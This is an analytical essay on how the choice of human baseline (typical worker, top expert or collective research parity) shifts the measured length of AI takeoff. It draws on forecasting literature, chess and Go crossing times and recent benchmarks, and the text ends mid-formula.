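# Which human baseline starts the clock on AI takeoff

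## What the takeoff interval measures and why its start matters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the classic question about its length: once a machine with human-level general intelligence exists, how long will it be until some machine is radically superintelligent? He separated this from the question of when the human-level machine will arrive. Someone could believe both that such a machine is a century away and that takeoff would then last a week.

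Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, because that affects how much people can do in the meantime. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments with decades can try one policy after another and train new experts, but with only a few hours they must rely on what they prepared beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, still gives these ranges but cautions that researchers measure takeoff in different ways.

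Here, the *takeoff interval* is the calendar time from a stated level of AI ability, the *starting threshold*, to superintelligence. "Human level" is a much less definite starting threshold than it sounds.

### The marks on Bostrom's curve

Bostrom drew the takeoff as a rising curve of the most advanced AI system's ability over time. The takeoff begins when the curve reaches the "human baseline", the intellectual ability of "a representative human adult with access to the information sources and technological aids" of developed countries. The higher "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the civilization baseline.

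Both baselines are flat lines because Bostrom fixed them at their 2014 level. A human baseline needs a date, or AI may never pass it, because people with better tools can do more. A baseline that rose with the tools would delay the start of the takeoff, perhaps for as long as people could keep up by using the machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes the extreme case, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it for the task.

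Bostrom named a point between the two baselines the *crossover*, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work others do on it. Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, restated this in *Superintelligence 6* as a point where "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs", and used Google as an example. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would take a long time to have a noticeable effect. If Google's products also organised its employees' meals and thoughts and drove their cars, a 10% gain across all of them might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and Google would have reached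 crossover.

So crossover doesn't happen at a fixed level relative to human baselines. In the figure it comes before the civilization baseline, but Grace treats the curve's shape as an example, not a prediction. In her own toy model, a project starts at a tenth the size of the world and at first gets most of its improvement from outside help. It reaches crossover only once it has grown as large as the world.

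So the clock could start at any of at least three points on the same curve, and Bostrom chose the lowest. In Grace's reconstruction of his argument, human-level AI reaches crossover within minutes to years, and superintelligence follows within minutes to years of that. The premise she finds most controversial is that either growth will already be explosive before crossover or crossover is close. Starting the clock at crossover leaves this disputed period out of the takeoff interval, even if the predicted events and their dates stay the same.

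### What "human level" leaves open

Bostrom's human baseline is a representative adult, but AI can also be compared with other people. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it would take to get from normal-human-level AI to Einstein-level AI. Her question is interesting only if the two arrive at noticeably different times. The *lag* is the calendar time between two starting thresholds on the same course of events. For example, AI might perform as well as a median human (typical-worker parity) some years before it performs as well as the best specialists in each field (top-expert parity). Those years are the lag between two thresholds that people call "human level". Another threshold is collective parity, which is reached when all running AI systems together contribute as much research as a laboratory or a whole field does.

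*From AGI to ASI* defines both AGI and ASI relative to human performance. A system that matched but did not exceed human experts across a broad set of tasks would fall between the two definitions, and according to the report, it would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence. Parity with top experts can therefore be the start of takeoff for one writer and may be close to its end for another.

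The start of the clock also depends on how many tasks AI must do as well as humans. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the example of a waiter. If a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, AI never competes fully for the job, but this matters little. Requiring parity in every economically useful skill therefore sets the bar too high for what most people mean by human-level AI. Machine skills also improve at different rates, so by the time the weakest reaches the human level, many others will be far above it, and the first machine to pass the test may look "very super-human". Requiring a lower *task coverage*, meaning the share of a stated set of tasks on which AI has reached parity, starts the clock earlier. How much earlier depends on how long AI takes to reach parity on the last few tasks.

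Price is the easiest of the choices to overlook. AI Impacts asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. In one common usage, it qualifies because it can do the work (any-cost parity). In another, it qualifies only once it costs no more than the person it would replace (human-cost parity).

A usable starting threshold has to answer all of these questions at once, and few do. AI Impacts quotes a definition from two surveys of AI experts: machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This specifies the range of tasks and the price, but not which workers the machines are compared with. The entry on takeoff at the online forum LessWrong answers none of the questions. It defines the start as "a certain threshold of capability", often discussed as human-level.

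Loose definitions of AGI have already put its arrival dates years apart. In an interview reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI at 2028 or 2029. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) had remarked in February, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, that some people's forecast for AGI was already "negative two months", meaning they thought it had arrived in late 2025. If both dates are right under the definitions behind them, AGI by the second definition arrives two to four years after AGI by the first. The takeoff clock would then have been running for months under the first definition but not have started under the second.

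### Doing without a human baseline

One response is to define takeoff without a human baseline, as do several definitions listed in Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Tobias Baumann, who objects to thresholds as such, proposes tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. He argues that AI will probably overtake people in some domains and not in others, so there may be no moment at which it becomes "human-level".

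Baumann's objection is fair, and it counts against any threshold that doesn't state which tasks it covers. But the economic definitions measure growth, which can lag behind capability. A country could have AI systems far more capable than its best scientists and still show ordinary growth for a year or two while factories catch up. Christiano's test would not detect a takeoff during that time.

A measure of takeoff based on technological progress can still depend on a human comparison for its starting point. Cotra, who calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms, prefers to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. But she first supposes that AI can automate all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, which is a demanding starting threshold.

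### The arithmetic of moving the start

Writers disagree about where takeoff ends as well as where it starts, so isolating the effect of the start requires holding the endpoint fixed. Bostrom's strong superintelligence outclasses all of humanity combined. The LessWrong entry ends the takeoff with a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, already applies the word "superintelligence" to a system that can fully automate AI research, which others would treat as an intermediate stage. From here on, the endpoint is a single level of ability reached on a single date, whichever start is used.

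Write A for the date of the earlier starting threshold, B for the date of the later one and S for the date of superintelligence. Then

$$S - A = (S - B) + (B - A)$$

The interval from the earlier start equals the interval from the later start plus the lag. The lag, B − A, doesn't contain S at all, so an earlier start adds the same number of years whatever endpoint one has picked. The proportional change is another matter:

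$$\frac{S - A}{S - B} = 1 + \frac{\text{lag}}{\text{interval from the later start}}$$

Here the endpoint does matter, because a lag that is a small part of a long interval would make up most of a short one. The table illustrates this with a two-year lag, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Interval from the later start | Interval from the earlier start | Ratio | Bostrom's label |
|---|---|---|---|
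| 2 days | 2 years and 2 days | 366 | fast becomes moderate |
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 | moderate either way |
| 5 years | 7 years | 1.4 | moderate either way |
| 20 years | 22 years | 1.1 | slow either way |

Two people who expect exactly the same events on the same dates can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" or "moderate". The label "fast" is especially sensitive to the choice of start, since starting the clock even a few months earlier rules it out. Someone who predicts a takeoff of days needs to specify the start more precisely than someone who predicts a takeoff of twenty years, because nearly all the content of the shorter prediction lies in the choice of start.

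Current estimates are short enough for the choice of starting point to matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts its takeoff period at 1.5 years. That period runs from the "automated coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom uses a different start and end, so this figure isn't directly comparable with his ranges. If AI met a looser definition of human level one year before the automated coder (a hypothetical lag), the same forecast would give an interval of 2.5 years, two thirds longer.

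The 1.5 years also assume what the group calls full speed, with no regulation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which adopts the same period, full speed means that a lab puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. A lab that slowed down before reaching the later threshold would also lengthen the lag. The length of the lag depends on the course of events, so the two definitions alone don't determine it.

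Answers to an older survey are also much more sensitive to the choice of start over short horizons than over long ones. Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, in a study reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, and to say how likely it was that superintelligence (machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions) would follow within two years and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Suppose respondents had instead counted from a milestone two years earlier (again an invented lag). Superintelligence within two years would then have to arrive by the old start, so the 10% would fall almost to zero. The 75% would become the chance of superintelligence within 28 years of the old start, which is presumably only a little lower. The groups'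 median answers to the 30-year question differed by far more than that, ranging from 50% to 90%, so over the long horizon the choice of start matters much less than the disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

Starting the takeoff at an earlier threshold lengthens it and shortens the wait before it by the same amount, because the total time from today to superintelligence stays the same. Cotra applies this to forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two. She notes that they are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of AGI, which exaggerates how long they think getting from AGI to superintelligence will take.

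In another 2026 post, she wrote that changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast for people whose forecasts lie in the few-year range. Her own milestone for the full automation of AI research requires that progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. She calls that number pretty arbitrary, and has since defined separate stages of adequacy, parity and supremacy around it. Her remark about forecasts concerns the wait for the milestone, but a later milestone also shortens the takeoff interval if the date of superintelligence stays the same. Suppose superintelligence is due in five years and a stricter definition turns a two-year forecast for the milestone into a four-year one. The takeoff interval then drops from three years to one.

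## A typical worker or the best expert

Comparing AI with an individual person means choosing a population and a rank within it. An AI system can program far better than the median adult but worse than the median programmer, because most adults can't program. A definition based only on "a typical human" therefore covers at least two starting thresholds, and AI may reach them years apart.

### Typical among whom

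In their survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they found it elusive and expected respondents to resist it. One expert still wrote back that they didn't know what a typical human was. In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they might have done better to explain whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

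Müller and Bostrom said less about what "typical" means, which matters a great deal in skilled work. A typical adult has never performed surgery, so an AI that merely matched one would be useless in an operating theatre. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, with many years of training, since they were asking about people carrying out professions, but their definition doesn't make that clear. The same problem arises in programming, where an AI passes the median adult about as soon as it can write a short working program, but needs much more skill to pass the median professional.

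Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, removed this ambiguity. Their scale, "Levels of AGI", ranks AI systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. Above the lowest level, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as adults literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. A general system earns a level by reaching the required percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high.

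A percentile among skilled adults translates into a much higher percentile among all adults. If a share $s$ of adults has a skill, and each of them is better at it than everyone else, then someone at percentile $p$ of the skilled group stands at

$$1 - s(1 - p)$$

among all adults. The last column of the table takes $s$ to be 2%, an invented figure.

| Level | Standing among adults with the skill | Standing among all adults |
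|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 99th percentile |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 99.8th percentile |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 99.98th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than every human | better than every human |

With these numbers, moving from the median practitioner to the top 1% covers about half of the skilled scale but less than one percentile point of the general scale. A chart comparing AI with all adults would barely show that improvement. Neither scale measures how much work or time the improvement takes, because percentiles rank people without measuring the differences in ability between them.

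Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. They place OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional AGI. So when two people say "AGI", one may mean performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the other at the 99th.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different baseline, the well-educated adult. It adapts the tests that psychologists use to measure human cognitive abilities, and scores an AI in ten areas worth 10% each, including reasoning, working memory, mathematics and speed. An AI that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. A system with no such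 memory but full marks in everything else would score 90%.

This baseline is above the median adult in some respects, since the mathematics includes calculus, but far below the median practitioner in others. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't measuring economically valuable specialised know-how, or the combined skills of all educated people. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do a surgeon's job, like most well-educated adults.

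*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for specifying exactly who the comparison person is. It also confirms that the systems tested in 2025 fall short, because the definition requires a system to match that person across the whole profile. But the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. If it may, the clock could start earlier than if the system has to take up tasks by itself.

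*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It rejects the well-educated adult as a standard of generality, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Surgeons and other adults are closer together in how quickly they could learn surgery than in how well they operate today, because much of the difference between them is training. For a takeoff clock, performance seems to me the more useful measure only when the AI has already been trained, which is usually the case by the time anyone compares it with a person.

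### The best expert

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in an essay usually dated to 1965, set a much higher bar. His "ultraintelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because of the word "any", the machine must far surpass the best chess player at chess, the best physicist at physics, and the top specialist in every other field. A machine would match top experts before it met this definition.

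An AI at the 99th percentile of a profession with a million members would still rank below ten thousand of them. If the field's progress depends mainly on a few dozen exceptional people, such an AI might add little to what they do.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. These definitions assume a single scale of intelligence, as Chalmers acknowledges. The most intelligent human on that scale needn't be the best at any particular job, so AI+ could arrive before an AI that beats every specialist.

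He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, which he calls conservative, and says that "within years" would not be unreasonable. He adds that some people would expect the last step, from AI+ to AI++, to take days or less. If it does, almost all of the time between AI and AI++ is spent getting from the level of the average person to that of the best one.

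The two steps also rest on different reasons. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion applies from AI+ onwards: a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one than they can, which could design a better one still. For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers appeals to the way computer technology always advances. A clock that starts at the average human therefore includes ordinary progress as well as the explosion. A test of Good's argument should start at AI+, unless many average-level systems could speed up AI research together, in which case the feedback would begin earlier.

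Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence covers the whole range from a typical human to well beyond the best one. The survey therefore can't show whether the low median answer for the two-year horizon reflects doubts about an intelligence explosion or a belief that AI would need more than two years just to get from the level of a typical human to that of the best.

An older poll that Müller and Bostrom describe comes closer to separating them. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI when machines would have an even chance of reaching several levels. The answers were 2030 for passing the school exams of nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. A clock started at the nine-year-old level would run 15 years longer than one started at the Nobel level. With so few respondents, the dates aren't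 very reliable. Morris and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models had passed some versions of the Turing test. If those versions count, machines reached that level at least 16 years early. Nobel-level research will then follow five years later only if it comes early by a similar amount.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Bostrom froze his baselines at their 2014 level. A definition can likewise freeze them at today's level by comparing how an AI would perform if it were dropped into the present day with how today's workers perform using today's tools.

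How much a moving bar matters depends on how fast it moves. Suppose that AI is $G$ points below the human level on some test and gains $a$ points a year, while people gain $h$ points a year. Against a fixed baseline AI needs $G/a$ years to catch up, and against a moving one it needs

$$\frac{G}{a - h}$$

years. With invented values of 100 points for the gap and 20 points a year for AI, the fixed bar gives five years. If people gain five points a year, catching up takes 6.7 years, and if they gain 15, it takes 20. If people improve as fast as AI does, it never catches up.

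Chess has good records of both human and program strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise and fall with players' results against each other. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks the record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a study of 2.8 million decisions by elite players, also say that AI has arguably enhanced human play. But Rybka's rating was above Carlsen's record too, so the crossing date is 2006 by either record. Programs had gained more than 40 points a year on average since 1957, so the 31 points added to the human record were less than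 an average year's gain for programs.

If players could copy the program's moves during the game, it would never surpass them. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in such comparisons may use AI tools, and suggest that it could depend on the task. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who has none, because the assisted driver is the one it would replace.

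That makes sense for deciding what to put on the road. It suits a takeoff clock less well, because the performance of a person who relies on an AI system partly reflects the system. But a frozen baseline becomes less relevant every year. An AI that matches the programmers of 2020 might be no use to an employer in 2026. A moving baseline can also change the lag between typical and best. If top experts gain more from AI tools than median workers do, the gap between the two groups widens while AI is crossing it, and the lag grows. The lag shrinks if median workers gain more.

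### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that a "village idiot" and Einstein are next to each other on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond any human. People wrongly picture the two at opposite ends, he thought. He argued that their brains have the same parts and that any genetic differences between them are small adjustments. He wrote that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

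If Yudkowsky is right and the distance between brain designs is a guide to development time, the choice between a typical human and the best one hardly matters, because AI will go from one to the other almost at once. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, since getting from one design to a very similar one can still take years of work.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this picture, arguing that human performance varies enormously, even within a profession. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Some claim a tenfold spread among programmers, though others dispute it. In one year's Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. People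 with nearly identical bodies also run at very different speeds, and the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

But AI Impacts doesn't think this spread shows how hard it is to improve an AI. Each generation is born with new harmful mutations, and if some of these impair thinking, people will differ in ability however hard or easy it is to build a better brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part will make it better. This weakens both the argument that the crossing will be quick because human brains are similar and the argument that it will be slow because human performance varies widely. How long AI has taken to make the crossing is better evidence.

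### Crossing times in games and images

The table collects the cases that AI Impacts documented. They start and finish at different human levels, so their lengths aren't directly comparable.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | respectable amateur, 1952 | beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 |
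| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | recent learner, 1998 | strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease | just below expert, 1996 | level with eye specialists, 2016 | 20 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained volunteer, 2012 | one trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| *Jeopardy!* | lower champion level | above the world champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 |

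Most of these intervals start when machines match a beginner, whereas the lag in question starts when they match a typical practitioner. A rough adjustment is possible for chess. Machines went from a rating of about 800 to 2902 in 49 years, or 43 points a year. By convention, an average player is rated 1500 and a professional 2200. If progress had been linear, which is only approximately true, machines would have reached the average player around 1973 and the professional around 1990. They would then have passed the best human 33 years after matching the average player and 16 years after matching the professional. Moving the starting point from a beginner to a professional therefore shortens the interval by two thirds, from 49 years to 16.

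*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the median practitioner of many cognitive tasks is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The chess ratings also fit this claim. An average chess player is 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below Carlsen's record. Under the standard Elo formula, that player would score about one point in 2,800 games against Carlsen at his peak. If other skills are like this, starting the clock at the median practitioner leaves most of the range from beginner to world's best still to cross.

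The start and finish of a crossing are often hard to date. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives only an upper limit for the starting date and relies partly on informed guesses, because early programs rarely played in tournaments. The finishing date also required inference. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but winning one match doesn't prove superiority. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so it would probably have beaten Ke Jie more often than not unless he was much stronger than the May version.

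For StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts up to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa five games to nil. MaNa was not the best human player, and seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar also compares less well with humans if it has to issue commands at human speed, so adding that requirement would move the crossing to a later date.

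The quick result for labelling photographs depends on especially little human data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five volunteers, who had five guesses and no time limit to name what each photograph showed. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The 2012 program AlexNet got about 85%, which beat the median volunteer but not the best. The upper mark was 94.9%, scored by one annotator who had studied the categories, and a program passed it in 2015. Hardly anybody practises this task, so nobody knows what the best human could do, and the three years from 2012 to 2015 may cover only the lower part of the human range.

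Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists diagnose from images of the back of the eye, had the smallest gap at the start. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists, who detected 82% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95% of the healthy ones. The first program, in 1996, detected 88% and cleared 84%, so it already caught more disease than the specialists and fell short only by raising more false alarms. Johnson estimates that it took about ten years from there to reach expert level. But the program that matched the specialists came from Google in late 2016, twenty years after the first, so a small initial gap doesn't guarantee a short lag.

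These histories are evidence against the idea that AI always passes quickly through the human range, but they are weaker evidence about how long it will take next time. AI Impacts points out that most of the cases it knows well are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that past rates are less informative if AI begins to improve itself. Calendar time also depends on effort, since a few enthusiasts may need decades to make progress that a large company could make in a year or two. Much of the human range in Go or chess also comes from differences in practice. Among people who had all trained equally hard, the range would be narrower and AI would presumably cross it faster.

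### Who the humans were in newer tests

More recent tests compare general-purpose AI with people, and the choice of people again affects when AI reaches parity. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The people who tried it averaged 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two of them, so the same test-takers give a human baseline of 60% for the average individual and 100% for the panel as a whole.

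AI passed the average person's score around the beginning of 2026. The leading models scored in the low to mid-50s in December 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Systems that wrapped a model in additional search may have passed 60% slightly earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, still short of the panel's score. The lag between passing the average person and matching the panel was therefore at least seven months.

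Different people on the panel can solve different puzzles, however, so a panel of average people can reach 100% even if no single person solved them all. The best individual's score could lie anywhere between the average and 100%. GPT-6 Astra may already be above the best person and below the panel. Treating 100% as the top human score therefore replaces an individual baseline with a pooled one.

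GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, compares AI with experienced professionals on work products from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering drawings. The professionals who supplied the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and other professionals judged their work against the AI's without knowing which was which. If the graders rate the AI's work as good as the professional's or better half of the time, that is a rough sign of parity with an experienced practitioner. The median member of the occupation probably has less experience, so AI may match a typical worker on these tasks before it reaches that score. The professionals weren't necessarily the best in their fields, so a higher score wouldn't establish that AI matches the top experts.

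METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time skilled humans need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The people METR timed for its original 2025 study were mostly professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience, but they were often new to the particular code they were working on. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems.

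A difference of that size moves the dates considerably. If the comparison people are $k$ times as slow as another group, and the horizon doubles every $D$ months, then reaching the same horizon in the faster group's time takes an additional

$$D \log_2 k$$

months. With an invented doubling time of six months, the delay would be 14 months for a factor of 5 and 25 months for a factor of 18. The factor comes from a small number of problems and mostly reflects familiarity with the code, so it wouldn't apply to every task. It does show that two groups of competent programmers can differ by a year or more on the takeoff clock.

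### From single tasks to whole jobs

A program that detects eye disease as well as a specialist can't do the rest of the specialist's job, which includes talking to patients and operating on them. The same caution applies to general-purpose AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on how much AI's abilities can differ from humans', excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities. A person who does very well on a reasoning test can usually learn many other things, but that isn't necessarily true of an AI system.

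Crossing times for single skills don't simply carry over to a job either. Suppose a job requires several skills, and AI has to reach the human level in all of them. It matches a typical practitioner when the last skill gets to the typical level, and matches the best practitioner when the last skill gets to the best level. Write $T_i$ and $B_i$ for the dates on which skill $i$ reaches each level. The lag for the whole job is

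$$\max_i B_i - \max_i T_i$$

The lag for a whole job can be much longer or shorter than the lag for a particular skill. In an invented example, AI goes from typical to best at reading scans between 2016 and 2018, and at talking to patients between 2027 and 2035. The lag for the job is eight years, although the lag for reading scans is only two. If AI instead made that progress between 2016 and 2028 for scans, and between 2027 and 2029 for talking to patients, the lag for the job would be two years, although the lag for scans would be twelve.

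In general, the lag is at least as long as the crossing time of the skill that reaches the typical level last, and no longer than the crossing time of the skill that reaches the best level last. To estimate the lag for surgery or programming, we would need crossing times for those late skills. We can't get them from the histories of chess, Go and image labelling, because success at those tasks is easy to score, which may also be why AI came to them early.

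## The research capacity of a laboratory, a field or a civilization

A single AI system as good as the best specialist in every field would still be only one worker. The staff of a leading AI company build on one another's results, and one more brilliant colleague rarely changes how fast the company advances. The system's owner, however, can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Some writers therefore compare all running AI systems together with a group of people, and start the clock when the systems collectively match that group.

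The start of takeoff depends on which group serves as the baseline. Bostrom's civilization baseline covers all of humanity, and he put it partway through the takeoff rather than at the start. One company's research staff is millions of times smaller. AI could match that staff years before it matched humanity, so "collective parity" is as vague as "human level" until someone specifies the group.

### Parity with the world's researchers

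*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the world's human researchers as its baseline. It defines "AI research effort" as the research-relevant thinking that all active AI systems contribute, measured by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. AI and human effort reach parity when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

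Elsewhere MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans can. AI could meet one description without meeting the other. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins, did in one year what they estimate would have taken experimenters 80 years, but it can't do the rest of a biologist's work. Enough specialised programs like it could add as much research as doubling the number of researchers would, and still leave most kinds of research to people.

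Growth rates are the main reason for choosing this threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by no more than 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold while the computing power available to run models rises 2.5-fold. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, so on these estimates AI research effort grows at least 600 times as fast as human research effort.

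This growth barely affects total research effort while AI's contribution is small. Suppose human effort is 100 units on an arbitrary scale, and AI adds 4 units one year before parity, 100 at parity and 2,500 one year after. Total effort nearly doubles in the year before parity, from 104 units to 200, then grows about 13-fold in the following year, to about 2,600.

Such fast growth also makes the exact definition of parity less important. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it goes from half the human level to twice the human level in about five months. At fivefold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative figure for the decade after parity, it takes about ten months.

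In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected parity within two decades and thought it might come well within one. They pointed to tests such as a set of PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 did little better than guessing but the best models outperformed experts 18 months later. They acknowledged that test questions are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment. The 25-fold figure also assumes that current trends last until parity and that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second assumption reasonable but say that others might disagree.

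### Taking the people or the machines away

Cotra distinguishes her three stages by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people, or all the AI systems, disappeared from it. This doesn't require anyone to count equivalent researchers.

AI research reaches *adequacy* when it would continue, however slowly, without any humans. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when progress would be faster without the humans. The numbers in the table are invented, and 100 is the pace of progress with both humans and AI.

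| Stage | Pace without humans | Pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Just past adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Just past parity | 25 | 20 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 3 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without farmers, because tractors don't run farms by themselves. Farming is therefore nowhere near adequacy, although its machines are indispensable. Chess is past supremacy, because a human who overrules the computer on their team only makes the team play worse.

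"Losing the AI systems" needs a date, as the human baseline does. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of Redwood Research's software engineering (SWE) post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, defines parity as the point at which a developer would do better to fire all its people than to go back to the AI of 2020.

Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. She expected parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because at parity AI research would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The Redwood post's summary lists her date for parity as early 2030 and the post's own median as early 2031. On Cotra's estimates, starting the clock at adequacy instead of supremacy adds about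 three years to the takeoff interval.

A practical drawback of adequacy as a starting threshold is that nobody would notice when AI systems reached it. Cotra points out that no company would hand over its research to AI systems that were only just capable of doing it.

Cotra's parity can also fall on a very different date from MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI assistants make 1,000 researchers as productive as 3,000. The assistants add the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, twice what MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition requires. But if they can't do anything without someone to direct them, they haven't even reached what Cotra calls adequacy.

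### How many copies match a group

Collective parity can come before or after individual parity, depending on how many copies can run. A simple formula shows how. Suppose that $M$ people working in parallel produce $M^k$ units of research, and that $N$ copies of an AI system produce $qN^k$. Here $q$ is the quality of one copy, measured as its output relative to one person's, and $k$ measures how well parallel work adds up. If $k$ is 1, twice as many workers do twice as much. If $k$ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. The copies match the people when

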